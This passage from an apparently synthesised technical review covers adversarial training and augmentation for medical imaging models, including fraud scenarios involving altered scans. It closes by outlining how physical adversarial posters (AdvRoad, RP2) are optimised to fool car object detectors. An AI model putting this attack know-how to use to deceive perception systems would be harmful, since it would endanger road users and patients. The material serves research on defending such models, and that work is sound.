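| Under AutoAttack at 4/255 | about 0 | 57.45 | about 0 | 59.00 |

On the other three tasks, the adversarially trained models kept an accuracy between 64.79% and 73.85% under AutoAttack, while the ordinary models again fell to about zero. Across all five tasks, adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images by between 2 and 12 points.

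Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often a clinic receives bad images. By the figures above, the adversarially trained model would have the higher average accuracy only if more than about 37% of tissue slides, or 24% of retinal scans, were as degraded as those in MedMNIST-C and the rest were clean. Few clinics would tolerate so many bad images, but a new scanner can alter every image, though usually less severely than in MedMNIST-C. An accuracy of 45.78% on corrupted tissue slides is a large improvement but still far too low for a diagnosis.

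The chest X-rays were an exception, because the adversarially trained model did not have the best accuracy on corrupted images and the model that used only nonrobust features still performed well on them. A pattern that an attacker can reverse may therefore survive ordinary degradation, as the earlier arithmetic for random noise suggests. Unlike noise, blur and compression erase fine detail systematically, which may be why nonrobust features failed on the other tasks, though Mouton and colleagues did not test this explanation.

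When the clean-image comparison was repeated with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the robust models lost slightly more accuracy. The overall pattern stayed the same, so the result doesn't depend on one choice of budget.

Image size is a more serious limit. A 224-by-224 image gives an attacker 49 times as many pixels to change as a 32-by-32 version. It also shows small lesions that the smaller version loses, and these experiments don't show how many of those lesions a robust model would miss. Mouton and colleagues expect similar trends at higher resolution, in 3D scans and in transformers, but acknowledge that they tested none of these. They studied only classification, used artificial corruptions instead of images from other sources, and did not train any model to withstand the corruptions they tested. Such training could close part of the gap with much less computation.

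### A CT study that found no loss

Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, report the opposite result, with better robustness and no significant loss of performance. Their model rates image quality so that a hospital can choose the lowest radiation dose that still gives usable scans. It takes CT images of a phantom, a plastic test object containing small cylinders, and predicts where a cylinder is and how confidently a person would see it.

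For each attacked task, half of the training loss came from clean images and half from adversarial images generated during training. The team had earlier retrained the model on adversarial examples made against its previous version, but this brought no robustness. The new training cut the success rate of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer, from 52% to 7%. When the training also covered attacks on the predicted position, the rate was 13%. The combined score for detecting and locating the cylinders did not change significantly.

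The task explains part of the difference from Mouton and colleagues' results. All 30,000 images show the same phantom in the same scanner, with cylinders of five diameters and two contrast levels. Tissue slides in nine classes offer many other patterns to exploit, but a model that has to find a disc of known brightness probably has few, so it loses little when training discourages their use.

Balli and colleagues' training was probably milder as well. They weighted clean and attacked images equally, whereas Mouton and colleagues gave the TRADES penalty five times the weight of the ordinary loss. Balli and colleagues do not state the attack budget they trained with. Their model resisted almost all one-step attacks that changed pixel brightness by up to about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 (2.5/255), but attacks of 0.1 succeeded about 60% of the time.

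The attack results also give reason for doubt. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed limit on its perturbation, so it should defeat an undefended model almost every time, but it succeeded only 52% of the time. A single-step attack reached 75%. Both results are among Athalye and colleagues' warning signs of gradient masking. The model outputs one continuous score, which the researchers converted into four classes for the attack, and this conversion may have weakened it. If the attack was already weak before the defence, the fall to 7% overstates what the defence achieved.

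The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. Balli and colleagues show that a model for a narrow task can gain some robustness with little loss of clean performance, but a hospital can't conclude from this that a diagnostic model would do the same. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) describes a loss of clean performance as the usual result for diagnostic models.

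### Separate normalisation for clean and attacked images

One proposed way to avoid the loss concerns batch normalisation, a layer found in many image networks. It rescales each internal signal x using the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the current batch of images, then applies two learned numbers, γ and β:

$$\hat{x} = \gamma \cdot \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

If a batch mixes clean and attacked images, both have to share the same batch-normalisation values. In 2019, *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* proposed giving each kind of image its own set while sharing all the other weights.

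Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021) brought this method to medicine in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*. They trained on 191,027 chest X-rays, 3,081 knee MRI slices and 6,691 patches of lung CT, using ten PGD steps. They measured AUC, the chance that a model scores a random image with the disease higher than a random image without it. With a single set of normalisation values, adversarial training clearly lowered the AUC on the two small datasets and lowered it less on the X-rays. With two sets, the AUC did not differ significantly from that of ordinary training on any of the three datasets.

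The finding of "no significant difference" does not rule out a modest loss, because the main X-ray test had only 202 scans and Han and colleagues counted a difference as significant only at p < 0.001. In their external test, on 22,433 X-rays from another institution, the model with two sets came close to the ordinary one but did slightly worse on an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and partial lung collapse. In the main test, both kinds of adversarially trained model were less accurate and less stable on pneumonia, possibly because only 2.4% of the training images showed it.

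The clearest benefit of adversarial training in the study was more useful saliency maps, which explain a model's output by highlighting the pixels that most affect it. Six radiologists rated the maps from 0 (useless) to 5 (points clearly to the disease). On X-rays, the average was 0.57 for the ordinary model and 2.69 for the adversarially trained one with two sets of values. In a smaller test with one radiologist, models trained on random noise scored 1.14 and 1.35, compared with 2.14 after adversarial training. These results are consistent with adversarial training moving a model towards features that people can see. Han and colleagues leave open whether better maps lead to better diagnoses.

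The method has a flaw that matters more in a clinic than on a benchmark. A deployed model has to use one of the two sets, and nobody can tell it whether an image is clean or attacked. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, measured how much the choice matters on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 (accuracy in per cent):

| Normalisation values in use | Clean | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
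|---|---|---|---|
| One shared set | 88.06 | 49.75 | 7.03 |
| Two sets, using the one for attacked images | 82.77 | 51.33 | 46.19 |
| Two sets, using the one for clean images | 94.91 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

The model can't be both accurate and robust at the same time. Han and colleagues attribute the preserved accuracy to the clean batch-norm set and the robustness to the adversarial set, so their AUC result doesn't show that a single deployed model would have both. A clinic could run each image through both sets and send it to a radiologist when the predictions differ. On CIFAR-10, though, the two sets differ in accuracy by 12 points on clean images, so they would disagree on at least 12% of those images.

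Zhang and colleagues also revised the explanation for why two sets help. They found that separate values of γ and β gave almost the full benefit, even with a shared mean and standard deviation. They concluded that two sets help because accuracy and robustness are separate tasks that each benefit from their own parameters, not because clean and attacked images are very different kinds of data.

Later methods try to avoid the choice at test time. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) uses two sets during training but keeps only the one for attacked images afterwards. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) drops the normalisation layers. On ImageNet, its network reached 74.06% clean accuracy, two points below ordinary training, and 23.56% under PGD at 8/255. The same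 kind of training with batch normalisation gave 59.28% and 13.57%. The improvement is large, but the network without batch normalisation still misclassified about three in four attacked images.

Using separate batch normalisation for clean and adversarial images does not always help in medicine. *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* tested it on slides of kidney cancer. Ordinary adversarial training lowered the AUC on clean images from 0.960 to 0.954. Adding separate normalisation lowered it further, to 0.946, and gave no better protection against PGD than ordinary adversarial training.

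These losses are probably small more because of the budget than the normalisation. The kidney cancer models were trained with a budget of 0.0015. Han and colleagues used 0.005, and Mouton and colleagues used 4/255, or about 0.016, which is about ten times the kidney cancer budget if all three used the same brightness scale. A smaller budget makes fewer features nonrobust, so the model loses less performance, but it is also protected only against smaller perturbations. Even at 0.0015, the score on a second, harder pathology task fell from 0.782 to 0.754. The task also affects the size of the loss outside imaging. Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, found that adversarial training reduced accuracy slightly on heart recordings with one channel and four classes, but considerably on recordings with twelve channels and nine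 classes.

### How medical studies test their defences

In the CIFAR-10 results above, the model with one shared set looked robust under ten-step PGD but not under AutoAttack. A medical study that trains on a mixture of clean and attacked images and tests with a short PGD attack could overstate its model's robustness in the same way.

Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, summarise 13 earlier studies of attacks and defences on medical images. Two of the summaries name FGSM as the attack, one names PGD with another gradient method, and one describes changing single pixels. None mentions AutoAttack or an attack tailored to a particular defence. The summaries are a line or two long, so they may leave out attacks used in some of the studies.

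Four of the studies discussed here describe their tests in enough detail to compare:

| Study | Images | Size in pixels | Attacks in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Chest X-rays, knee MRI, lung CT | 256×256, or 64×64 for lung patches | PGD |
| Neethunath and colleagues | Skin lesions | 224×224 | FGSM, 20-step PGD, two of AutoAttack's four attacks |
| Mouton and colleagues | Five kinds | 32×32 | AutoAttack |
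| Balli and colleagues | CT of a phantom | 256×256 | One-step gradient attack, Carlini-Wagner |

All four studies shrank their images to a fixed size. Only Mouton and colleagues ran the full AutoAttack, and they used the smallest images. Only Han and colleagues reported a separate test on another institution's images, and that test measured clean performance. None of the four therefore shows how a defended model withstands a strong attack on full-size images from a hospital that did not supply the training data.

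Other studies follow the same practices. *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* tested medical models with FGSM and PGD on images of 224 by 224 pixels, and aimed the attacks at the least likely class. Forcing a specific wrong answer is harder than causing any error, so the models may look more robust than they are. The study also trained each network ten times on different data splits, which most robustness studies can't do. *RobMedNAS*, which concerns models that synthesise medical images, used FGSM for the adversarial training itself, and so risks the catastrophic overfitting described earlier.

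Wiedeman and Wang came closest to an adaptive attack. Their defence combines several networks, on the assumption that a perturbation that fools one may not fool the others, so they rewrote both attacks to target all the networks at once. One of the attacks also smooths its perturbations, which makes it a more realistic test, because ordinary PGD leaves heart recordings with unnatural square steps that a clinician might notice.

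The benchmark by Neethunath and colleagues shows how a result can go wrong even with a fairly strong attack. They trained five networks to separate benign from malignant skin lesions, using ten PGD steps and a budget of 2/255, and tested them at 4/255. ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional design, kept 73.79% accuracy under the two AutoAttack components, far more than the other networks, and its clean accuracy fell only from 87.73% to 82.27%. DenseNet121 came second with 46.97%, and MobileNetV2, a small network for phones, kept 0.15%. They conclude that a network's design largely determines how well it can be defended.

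Some of their other figures make this ranking hard to trust. After adversarial training, ResNet50's accuracy was 60.15% on clean images but 82.73% under FGSM, and two other networks also did better under FGSM than on clean images. An attack designed to raise the error should not improve accuracy. ResNet50 and EfficientNet-B2 also had clean AUCs of 0.45 and 0.39, worse than guessing.

The study doesn't explain this, but batch normalisation is a possible cause. If the networks learned their normalisation values only from attacked images, they could perform worse on clean ones. All three networks with the odd result use batch normalisation in their standard form, and ConvNeXt does not. The apparent advantage of ConvNeXt could then come from its normalisation layers rather than the rest of its design. Each network was also trained only once, so the result could be due to chance. Repeating the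 test over several runs, and without batch normalisation in the older networks, would show which explanation is right.

### Training across several hospitals

Federated learning lets hospitals train one model together without sharing images. Each hospital trains a copy on its own data and sends the updated weights to a server, which averages them and returns the result for the next round.

In federated training, adversarial training greatly increases each hospital's computation but not the amount of data it sends, because the hospital generates perturbations locally and then discards them. With TRADES and ten attack steps, a round that took one hour of training takes nine. If the server waits for every hospital, one with a GPU a third as fast as the rest would stretch each round to 27 hours. Small hospitals are the most likely to have slow machines, and their patients are often the ones missing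 from the shared dataset.

The hospitals also have to agree on the intensity scale for the perturbation budget. CT measures density in Hounsfield units, and software converts a chosen range of them, called a window, into brightness. A budget of 4/255 corresponds to about 6 units in a 400-unit window and about 24 in a 1,500-unit lung window. Two hospitals using the same budget could therefore be training against attacks that differ about fourfold in size.

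Small local datasets also make adversarial training harder. When Han and colleagues cut their X-ray training set to 10% and then 1% (1,910 images), the AUC of their adversarially trained models fell for most diseases. Federated averaging is meant to make up for small datasets, but each hospital attacks its own copy of the model, which drifts from the shared one between rounds. Averaging several locally robust models may therefore not produce a robust model. Batch normalisation adds to the problem because the server would be averaging values from different scanners, and keeping two sets doubles the number of values to reconcile. Testing the final model also requires cooperation, because no single party holds enough images to attack it on everyone's patients.

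Federated learning also makes white-box attacks easier because every participating hospital receives all the model's weights. Anyone with access to the training system at one hospital can prepare an attack against all the others.

### Who would attack a diagnosis

In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues argued that medicine offers both motive and opportunity for adversarial attacks. As Wiedeman and Wang summarise the argument, some clinicians already choose unnecessary diagnoses to increase their income. Insurers respond by demanding proof, which may soon include an algorithm's output. Malicious software could then produce the profitable diagnosis by altering an image or recording before the algorithm analyses it, without changing the model. Han and colleagues add that a drug company could alter follow-up scans so that tumours appear to shrink.

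These scenarios are hypothetical, and two more recent papers also describe no real attack on a model in clinical use. Neethunath and colleagues, in December 2025, illustrate the danger with an invented example of someone hiding a malignant lesion. Balli and colleagues, in June 2026, use attacks only to find weaknesses in their own model.

The lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it looks. Wiedeman and Wang point out that even trained readers would struggle to detect this kind of fraud, because the correct diagnosis is often uncertain and the altered recording can look normal. An insurer that found a wrong diagnosis would probably blame the model or the doctor. But someone who can alter a file inside a hospital's system also has simpler options, such as writing a false report or swapping in another patient's scan, which adversarial training does nothing to prevent. An imperceptible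 perturbation is the best option only when an algorithm's output decides a payment and a person may check the image afterwards. The threat therefore depends on how insurers and regulators come to use these models, and it could grow quickly if automatic approval became common.

Wiedeman and Wang give another reason for concern, which applies even without an attacker. A model that is easy to attack relies on patterns that have little to do with the disease, and a change in recording conditions could disturb those patterns by accident. Mouton and colleagues' ordinary models collapsed on corrupted tissue slides and retinal scans, which supports this argument, but the chest X-ray results show that it doesn't hold for every task. A hospital worried mainly about a change of equipment would have to weigh adversarial training, with its extra compute and loss of clean accuracy, against other ways of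 preparing for the same change that need less compute.

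## Augmentation for differences between scanners, hospitals and patients

Two hospitals can get different images of the same patient because their MRI scanners use settings that give tissues a different contrast, or because their laboratories stain slides in different shades. Data augmentation can imitate such differences during training. But hospitals also differ in who their patients are and how common each disease is, and altering the images does little to account for those differences.

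### Which differences a transformation can imitate

*Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis* (Hoffmann, 2025), a tutorial on training with synthetic brain scans, divides distribution shift into three types. X stands for the image and Y for the correct answer.

- Covariate shift: the images look different, so P(X) changes, but a given image still calls for the same answer. A new scanner is the usual cause.
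- Prior shift: some answers become more or less common, so P(Y) changes.
- Concept shift: the same appearance now means something else, so P(Y|X) changes. A model that estimates age from brain scans may learn that enlarged ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled spaces, indicate old age. Children with Canavan disease often have them too.

Augmentation mainly addresses covariate shift, a change in how the images look. Prior shift, a change in how common each class is, can make a model unreliable even when the images resemble those it was trained on. If a model detects 90% of patients with a disease and correctly clears 90% of those without it, 79% of its alarms are correct in a hospital where 30% of patients have the disease, but only 22% are correct in a screening clinic where 3% have it. Developers can correct for this by changing how often each class appears in training or by adjusting the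 decision threshold.

| Difference between sites | What augmentation can do |
|---|---|
| Noise, blur, brightness | Imitate it directly |
| Stain colour, MRI contrast | Imitate it, given a model of the dyes or a map of the tissues |
| Resolution, slice thickness | Make sharp scans coarser, but not coarse scans sharper |
| Patient position | Tilt a flat image; turning the body needs 3D data |
| Anatomy and patient mix | Deform existing anatomy, or generate images from what a model has learned |
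| Disease prevalence | Nothing, unless it also changes the share of each class |

### Corruptions modelled on acquisition faults

Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024), in *MedMNIST-C*, built the degraded test images that Mouton and colleagues used, and turned the same corruptions into a training method. For each training image, the method works like this:

1. Take the list of corruptions for that kind of image. Pathology slides can have air bubbles and stain deposits, X-rays four kinds of noise, and skin photographs black corners from the dermatoscope.
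2. Pick one corruption from the list, or no change, with equal probability.
3. Draw its strength at random between the mildest and the most severe setting. For brightness, the factor might lie between 1.1 and 1.9.
4. Train on the result with the original label.

This adds one image operation per training example and no extra pass through the network. Di Salvo and colleagues tested it on 12 datasets with ResNet18, a small image network. Without augmentation, the network's AUC on corrupted images averaged 84.1 out of 100. The table shows the points gained over that baseline. RandAugment, a general-purpose method, applies ordinary image transformations from a fixed list, here one at a time.

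| Corrupted test images | RandAugment | Medical corruptions, tested on types left out of training | Medical corruptions, tested on the same types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 datasets | 3.9 | 4.0 | 9.2 |
| Skin lesions | 4.1 | 6.8 | 16.3 |
| Breast ultrasound | 6.7 | 8.5 | 12.7 |
| Blood cells | 1.3 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| Tissue cells | 0.8 | 0.9 | 9.3 |

For the middle column, Di Salvo and colleagues sorted the corruptions into five groups, such as noise, blur and colour, and tested each group on a model trained without it. More than half of the average gain disappeared, and the rest was no better than the gain from RandAugment. On tissue cells, almost all of the gain depended on using the same corruptions in training and testing. A hospital that knows which faults its equipment produces could still get the larger gain, but one preparing for an unknown scanner should expect a gain closer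 to 4 points.

Even the 4 points were measured on simulated faults, with no images from a new hospital. The method also applies one corruption at a time, whereas real scanners change several properties at once. The choice of network mattered too. Without these augmentations, a vision transformer lost about 7 points of balanced accuracy on the corrupted images and ResNet50 lost about 19.

### Randomising the stain

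Most pathology slides contain two dyes. Hematoxylin colours cell nuclei blue-purple and eosin colours the surrounding tissue pink, and the exact shades vary between laboratories and slide scanners. Stain colour jitter imitates this variation. It first calculates from each pixel's colour how much of each dye is present. In a common version, it then draws a random factor α close to 1 and an offset β close to 0 for each dye, and changes the amount s of that dye throughout the image:

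$$s' = \alpha s + \beta$$

Finally, the jitter converts the new stain amounts back into colours. *Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching* (2023) describes it as randomising the average stain level while leaving the other information intact. It takes a few operations per pixel.

*Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) tested stain jitter on Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node slides from breast cancer patients. The task was to decide whether a small patch of a slide contained a tumour. A model trained with stain jitter on slides from three hospitals reached 90.5% accuracy on slides from outside those hospitals. The best competing method reached 75.3%, in a comparison that included generic augmentations and techniques that try to make all hospitals look alike. This advantage is on real images from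 a new site, but Camelyon17 has only five hospitals, so the result covers at most two new ones.

Gao and colleagues attribute the advantage to breaking chance correlations across hospitals. If the hospital with the pinkest slides also contributes more tumours, a model can learn to associate pink with tumours. In their linear version of the problem, even unlimited images from the same three hospitals would not remove this correlation, because each hospital still contributes only one typical shade. Randomising the shade removes the correlation without adding a hospital.

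They also warn against randomising everything that differs between hospitals. In two of the training hospitals most patients had earlier-stage cancer, while nearly half of those in the third had later-stage cancer. Signs related to stage therefore vary by hospital, but they help identify tumours at all of them. Augmentations meant to make images from all hospitals look alike can distort cell shapes and remove those signs.

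The main alternative to jitter is stain normalisation, which converts every slide to one reference colour. *MorphGen* (2025) summarises earlier work in which stain augmentation clearly beat normalisation alone on external test sets. *Domain Adaptive Cascade R-CNN for MItosis DOmain Generalization (MIDOG) Challenge* (2021) combined the two by using normalisation as an augmentation, with the method and target colour chosen at random for each image.

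A generative network can instead learn realistic stain styles from several hospitals. *Structure-Preserving Multi-Domain Stain Color Augmentation using Style-Transfer with Disentangled Representations* (2021) tested this approach on Camelyon17 hospitals that were absent from the classifier's training data. The standard deviation of the tumour score between hospitals was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for ordinary colour changes and 0.22 for geometric changes such as rotation. Consistency matters because a hospital can't know in advance whether the classifier will perform poorly there.

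Recolouring whole slides takes a lot of computation, because a large pretrained encoder has to process thousands of patches again for every new colour. *LSA* (2025), a study of cervical cancer screening, instead trains a second network to predict how the encoder's output would change. The predictions are rough, removing a little over half of the difference between stain styles. The study trained on slides from one scanner, tested on 17 others, and compared several rates of augmentation with none. Augmentation consistently improved classification. This comparison isolates the effect of augmentation well, but it measures a change of scanner, which does not necessarily involve a new population of patients.

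Larger models have not removed the problem. *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?* (2026) examined models pretrained on large collections of tissue images. Without stain normalisation, their average balanced accuracy fell from 94.0% to 86.9%. Averaging the predictions for rotated and mirrored copies of each image recovered only 0.3 points. Rotation is the standard augmentation for pathology because tissue has no natural orientation, but it doesn't correct for differences in colour.

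### Synthetic MRI from label maps

MRI has no equivalent of the two dyes. The same fluid can look black or white depending on the scanner's settings, so small adjustments to existing scans can't cover the range. Domain randomisation replaces real scans with synthetic ones that vary far more.

Billot, Greve and colleagues (2021), in *SynthSeg*, used this method to train a network that segments brain scans, which means assigning every voxel (a 3D pixel) to an anatomical structure. The network never saw a real scan in training. Each of its 300,000 training steps used a new image, made as follows:

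1. Pick one of 1,020 label maps, which are 3D maps of a head that record the structure at every voxel but no brightness.
2. Rotate, stretch and bend the map at random.
3. Draw a random mean brightness μ and spread σ for each structure k, and fill in each voxel v according to its label L(v):

$$G(v) \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_{L(v)}, \sigma^2_{L(v)}\big), \qquad \mu_k \sim U(0,255), \quad \sigma_k \sim U(0,35)$$

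4. Multiply the image by a smooth random field, which imitates the uneven brightness of real MRI, and change the overall contrast.
5. Blur and downsample the image to imitate thick slices, then return it to the original grid.
6. Train the network to recover the deformed label map from the image.

The hippocampus may be bright in one image and dark in the next, so the network can't rely on the brightness of any structure and has to use shape and position. The labels match the images exactly, even if the original label map was slightly wrong, because each image was made from its labels.

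Billot and colleagues compared the network with one that had the same design and similar augmentation but was trained on real T1 scans, a common type of MRI. The Dice score measures how well a predicted region overlaps the true one, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

| Real test scans | Trained on real T1 scans | Trained on synthetic scans |
|---|---|---|
| T1, from a training source | 0.91 | 0.88 |
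| T1, 1,000 scans from seven other datasets | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| T1, eight people from another dataset | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Proton-density MRI of the same eight people | cannot segment | 0.84 |
| CT, six people | cannot segment | 0.76 |

For a hospital that uses ordinary T1 scans, the advantage is small. The reference labels for the 1,000 scans came from automatic software, and Billot and colleagues treat all scores above 0.85 on such labels as equally good, so 0.86 and 0.87 count as equal. The eight-person dataset had manual labels and showed a clearer gain. The main benefit is that one network also works on kinds of scan it was not trained on. On CT, the best competing method scored 0.71, though six people are too few for a precise comparison.

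Synthetic training images worked better when they were less realistic. When Billot and colleagues narrowed the range of synthetic contrast and resolution to match each target dataset and retrained the network for it, the Dice score fell by an average of 2.6 points on a 100-point scale. Later work still exaggerates the variation. Hoffmann notes that MRI brightness typically drifts by 10 to 20% across an image, but suggests starting with drifts of up to 50%. *Deep infant brain segmentation from multi-contrast MRI* (2025) also describes artefacts deliberately made much stronger than those in real scans.

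Random bending was less successful at imitating unusual anatomy than simulation was at varying contrast, so anatomical variety still had to come from real patients. Among the 3% of patients with the largest ventricles in one dataset, adding 1,000 automatically labelled brains, many from older or ill people, to the 20 manually labelled ones in the training set raised the score by 4.7 points.

Training SynthSeg took about seven days on one GPU, though the method needs few labelled brains. According to Hoffmann, very large networks that align pairs of scans can take a month or longer to train. In his comparison across 14 settings, published domain-randomised methods trailed the best competitor by at most 2.3 Dice points on average. He developed several of those methods himself, so the comparison is useful but not independent, and he estimated some of the figures from graphs.

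The method fails on anything missing from the synthetic training images. Hoffmann lists rare lesions, the ripple-like artefact called Gibbs ringing, and noise from breathing and pulse, which is hard to simulate. The MedMNIST-C experiment had the same weakness, but this method uses a much wider range of training images, so an omission is less likely.

### Turning the patient: X-rays made from CT

A chest X-ray is a two-dimensional projection of the body. If the patient stands slightly turned, the bones overlap differently, and rotating the finished image can't reproduce that. Fok, Fieselmann and colleagues (2024) solved this in *Adversarial robustness improvement for X-ray bone segmentation using synthetic data* by computing X-rays from three-dimensional CT scans. They use "adversarial" to refer to badly positioned patients, not attacks.

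The images came from CT scans of 116 people, in which existing software marked the collarbones in 3D. Simulating X-ray beams through each scan and its markings produced an X-ray image with the collarbones already labelled. Moving the simulated X-ray source around the body from −20° to 20° in steps of 2° gave 21 images per person. Images of 96 people were used for training and those of the other 20 for testing.

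Three networks of the same design were trained on about 3,400 real X-rays in which experts had marked the collarbones. One also received 288 synthetic images of well-positioned patients, and another received 2,016 synthetic images covering all angles. The table gives Dice scores out of 100.

| Training data | Synthetic, −20° to −12° | Synthetic, −2° to 2° | Synthetic, 12° to 20° | 350 real X-rays |
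|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 79.12 | 83.79 | 76.71 | 92.58 |
| Real and straight synthetic | 87.14 | 89.61 | 86.02 | 91.96 |
| Real and all synthetic | 88.50 | 89.21 | 88.95 | 92.30 |

At the largest rotations, the network trained on all angles scored 9.4 and 12.2 points higher than the one trained only on real images. The network whose synthetic training images were all straight gained 8.0 and 9.3 points, so most of the improvement came from training on synthetic X-rays or on the way the software marks bones. Only about 1.4 to 2.9 points can come from training on images of rotated patients, and the larger number of images may explain part of that.

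Synthetic data brought no improvement on the real X-rays. This doesn't rule out a benefit, because Fok and colleagues didn't select those X-rays for rotation, and badly positioned images were rare in their data. They leave a test on real, rotated patients to future work. Until someone runs it, the evidence supports CT-based X-rays more as a way to measure how a model responds to rotation than as a way to improve the model in a clinic.

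### Images from generative models

Transforming existing images doesn't produce new patients, so researchers have turned to diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise step by step. Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, used one to balance a dataset of chest X-rays by sex and race. Their procedure had four steps:

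1. Fine-tune Stable Diffusion, a general image generator, on 68,000 real X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR dataset. The text prompt for each gives the patient's age, race and sex, followed by the radiologist's summary.
2. Take each summary in the training set and write new prompts that combine it with every pairing of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups.
3. Generate the images and check each one with separate models that estimate sex, race and age. After repeated failures, discard the prompt.
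4. Train a disease classifier on the 565,154 accepted images, either mixed with 66,000 real ones or before them.

Training the generator took up to 80 GPU-hours, and producing the images took another 360. This is a modest amount of compute, needed only once, and the images can be reused for many later models.

Moroianu and colleagues tested the classifiers on four datasets from institutions that had supplied no training images. Mixing in the synthetic data changed the AUC as follows:

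| Test images | Real data only | Real and synthetic mixed |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, the training source | 0.772 | 0.770 |
| CheXpert | 0.700 | 0.730 |
| NIH | 0.661 | 0.696 |
| PadChest | 0.721 | 0.753 |
| VinDr | 0.641 | 0.641 |

The gains appeared on three of the four external datasets but not on the training source, so a hospital that tested only on its own patients would have missed them. The gains levelled off at about 300,000 synthetic images. Training on synthetic images first, then real ones, worked better, with an AUC of 0.798 on the training source and 0.726 on NIH. That order also reduced the gap in missed diagnoses between groups by 19.3%.

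Researchers differ on how much real data to keep. In the chest X-ray experiments of *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, training on synthetic images alone gave the best balance of accuracy and fairness. Moroianu and colleagues found that a classifier trained only on synthetic images did slightly worse than one trained only on real images when both were tested on data from the training source. Adding real images to the synthetic ones never significantly reduced performance.

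The quality checks tested sex, race and age but not disease, so an image with a missing or invented finding could pass. An existing classifier recognised the intended diseases with an AUC of 0.81 in the synthetic images, compared with 0.88 in real ones, which suggests that some labels don't match what the images show. In *Synergistic pairing of synthetic image generation with disease classification modeling*, a physician reviewed every generated image and removed the improbable ones. Reviewing 565,154 X-rays this way would take almost 1,600 hours at ten seconds each.

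Generators can also copy or exaggerate the imbalance they are meant to correct. The real training set had 45,102 X-rays of White patients and 2,452 of Asian patients. The synthetic set had 97,903 images for the Asian group, but the generator could learn how that group differs from others only from the 2,452 real X-rays. The checks rejected 9.4% of prompts, almost all because of race, and Moroianu and colleagues suspect the unbalanced training data as one reason. The race classifier was right on 98% of the synthetic images they used to choose the generator, compared with 95% of real X-rays. The generator may have learned a stereotype that is easier to recognise than real patients.

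There is less evidence for rare diseases. Moroianu and colleagues reused existing radiology summaries, so they multiplied rare and common findings alike. The review *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* proposes generating extra cases of conditions such as a collapsed lung, but warns that unrepresentative images can introduce new biases and artefacts. If all the images of one disease are synthetic and the rest are real, the classifier can also learn to spot generated images instead of the disease, which only a test on real cases would reveal.

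### Transformations that erase the finding

A transformation that is too strong can hide a finding while the label stays the same, just as an attack can erase a faint lesion. Hoffmann's suggested starting ranges, which include blur with a standard deviation of up to 2 mm and noise of up to 10% of the brightness range, work for large brain structures. But the strongest blur leaves a round lesion 4 mm across with only about 20% of its contrast at the centre. If the lesion was brighter than its surroundings by 30% of the range, the difference shrinks to 6%, which is less than the strongest noise in a single voxel.

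Sometimes nobody knows what label an augmented image should have. If a brain scan is bent for a segmentation task, the same bend can be applied to the label map. If the task is to estimate the brain's age, bending the scan may make the brain look older or younger by an unknown amount. Hoffmann therefore recommends ordinary training for age estimation unless the team carefully restricts the transformations.

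He also advises generating and inspecting 20 to 30 examples after every change of settings. For a model that detects lesions, a radiologist could read those examples without seeing the labels. If the radiologist misses lesions that were visible in the original scans, the transformation is too strong.

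## Adversarial training for driving perception and prediction

A physical attack on a car changes an object in the scene, not the camera image. Unlike diagnosis models, driving models also output boxes around objects, distances in metres and the future paths of other road users. Adversarial training for driving therefore needs a different inner attack. Several studies instead use a fixed set of attacked images, which makes their results harder to interpret.

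### Attacks that survive distance, angle and light

A printed pattern has no per-pixel budget. It can use any colour the printer can reproduce, but only inside its own outline, and it has to work in most of the views that a camera might get. With these changes, the objective of Mądry and colleagues becomes:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T} \, L\big(\theta, R(x,\delta,t), y\big) \Big]$$

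S is the set of printable patterns of a given size, and t is one combination of distance, angle and lighting. The function R draws the pattern δ into the scene x as the camera would see it. Researchers call the averaging over t "expectation over transformation".

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats! Road-Style Adversarial Creation Attack for Visual 3D Detection*, used this averaging to design posters that lie flat on the road and make a car detect a vehicle that isn't there. Their method, AdvRoad, repeats four steps:

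1. Pick a random spot on the road, 7 to 10 m from the car.
2. Calculate where the poster's four corners would appear in the camera image, and fill in the pixels between them.
3. Run the detector and compute its loss for the output the attacker wants, a vehicle standing on the poster.
4. Adjust the poster to lower that loss.

They also vary the brightness and contrast at random so that the poster still fools the detector after printing. A poster that fooled the detector in only one or two frames would have little effect, because the driving software would probably dismiss the object as sensor noise.

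Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), an earlier attack on road signs, also averages over views. It uses a mask to keep the pattern on the sign and penalises colours that printers can't reproduce. *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations* (2023) argues that attacking a car with several cameras, which compares views over time, also requires the pattern to keep a consistent position in 3D space.

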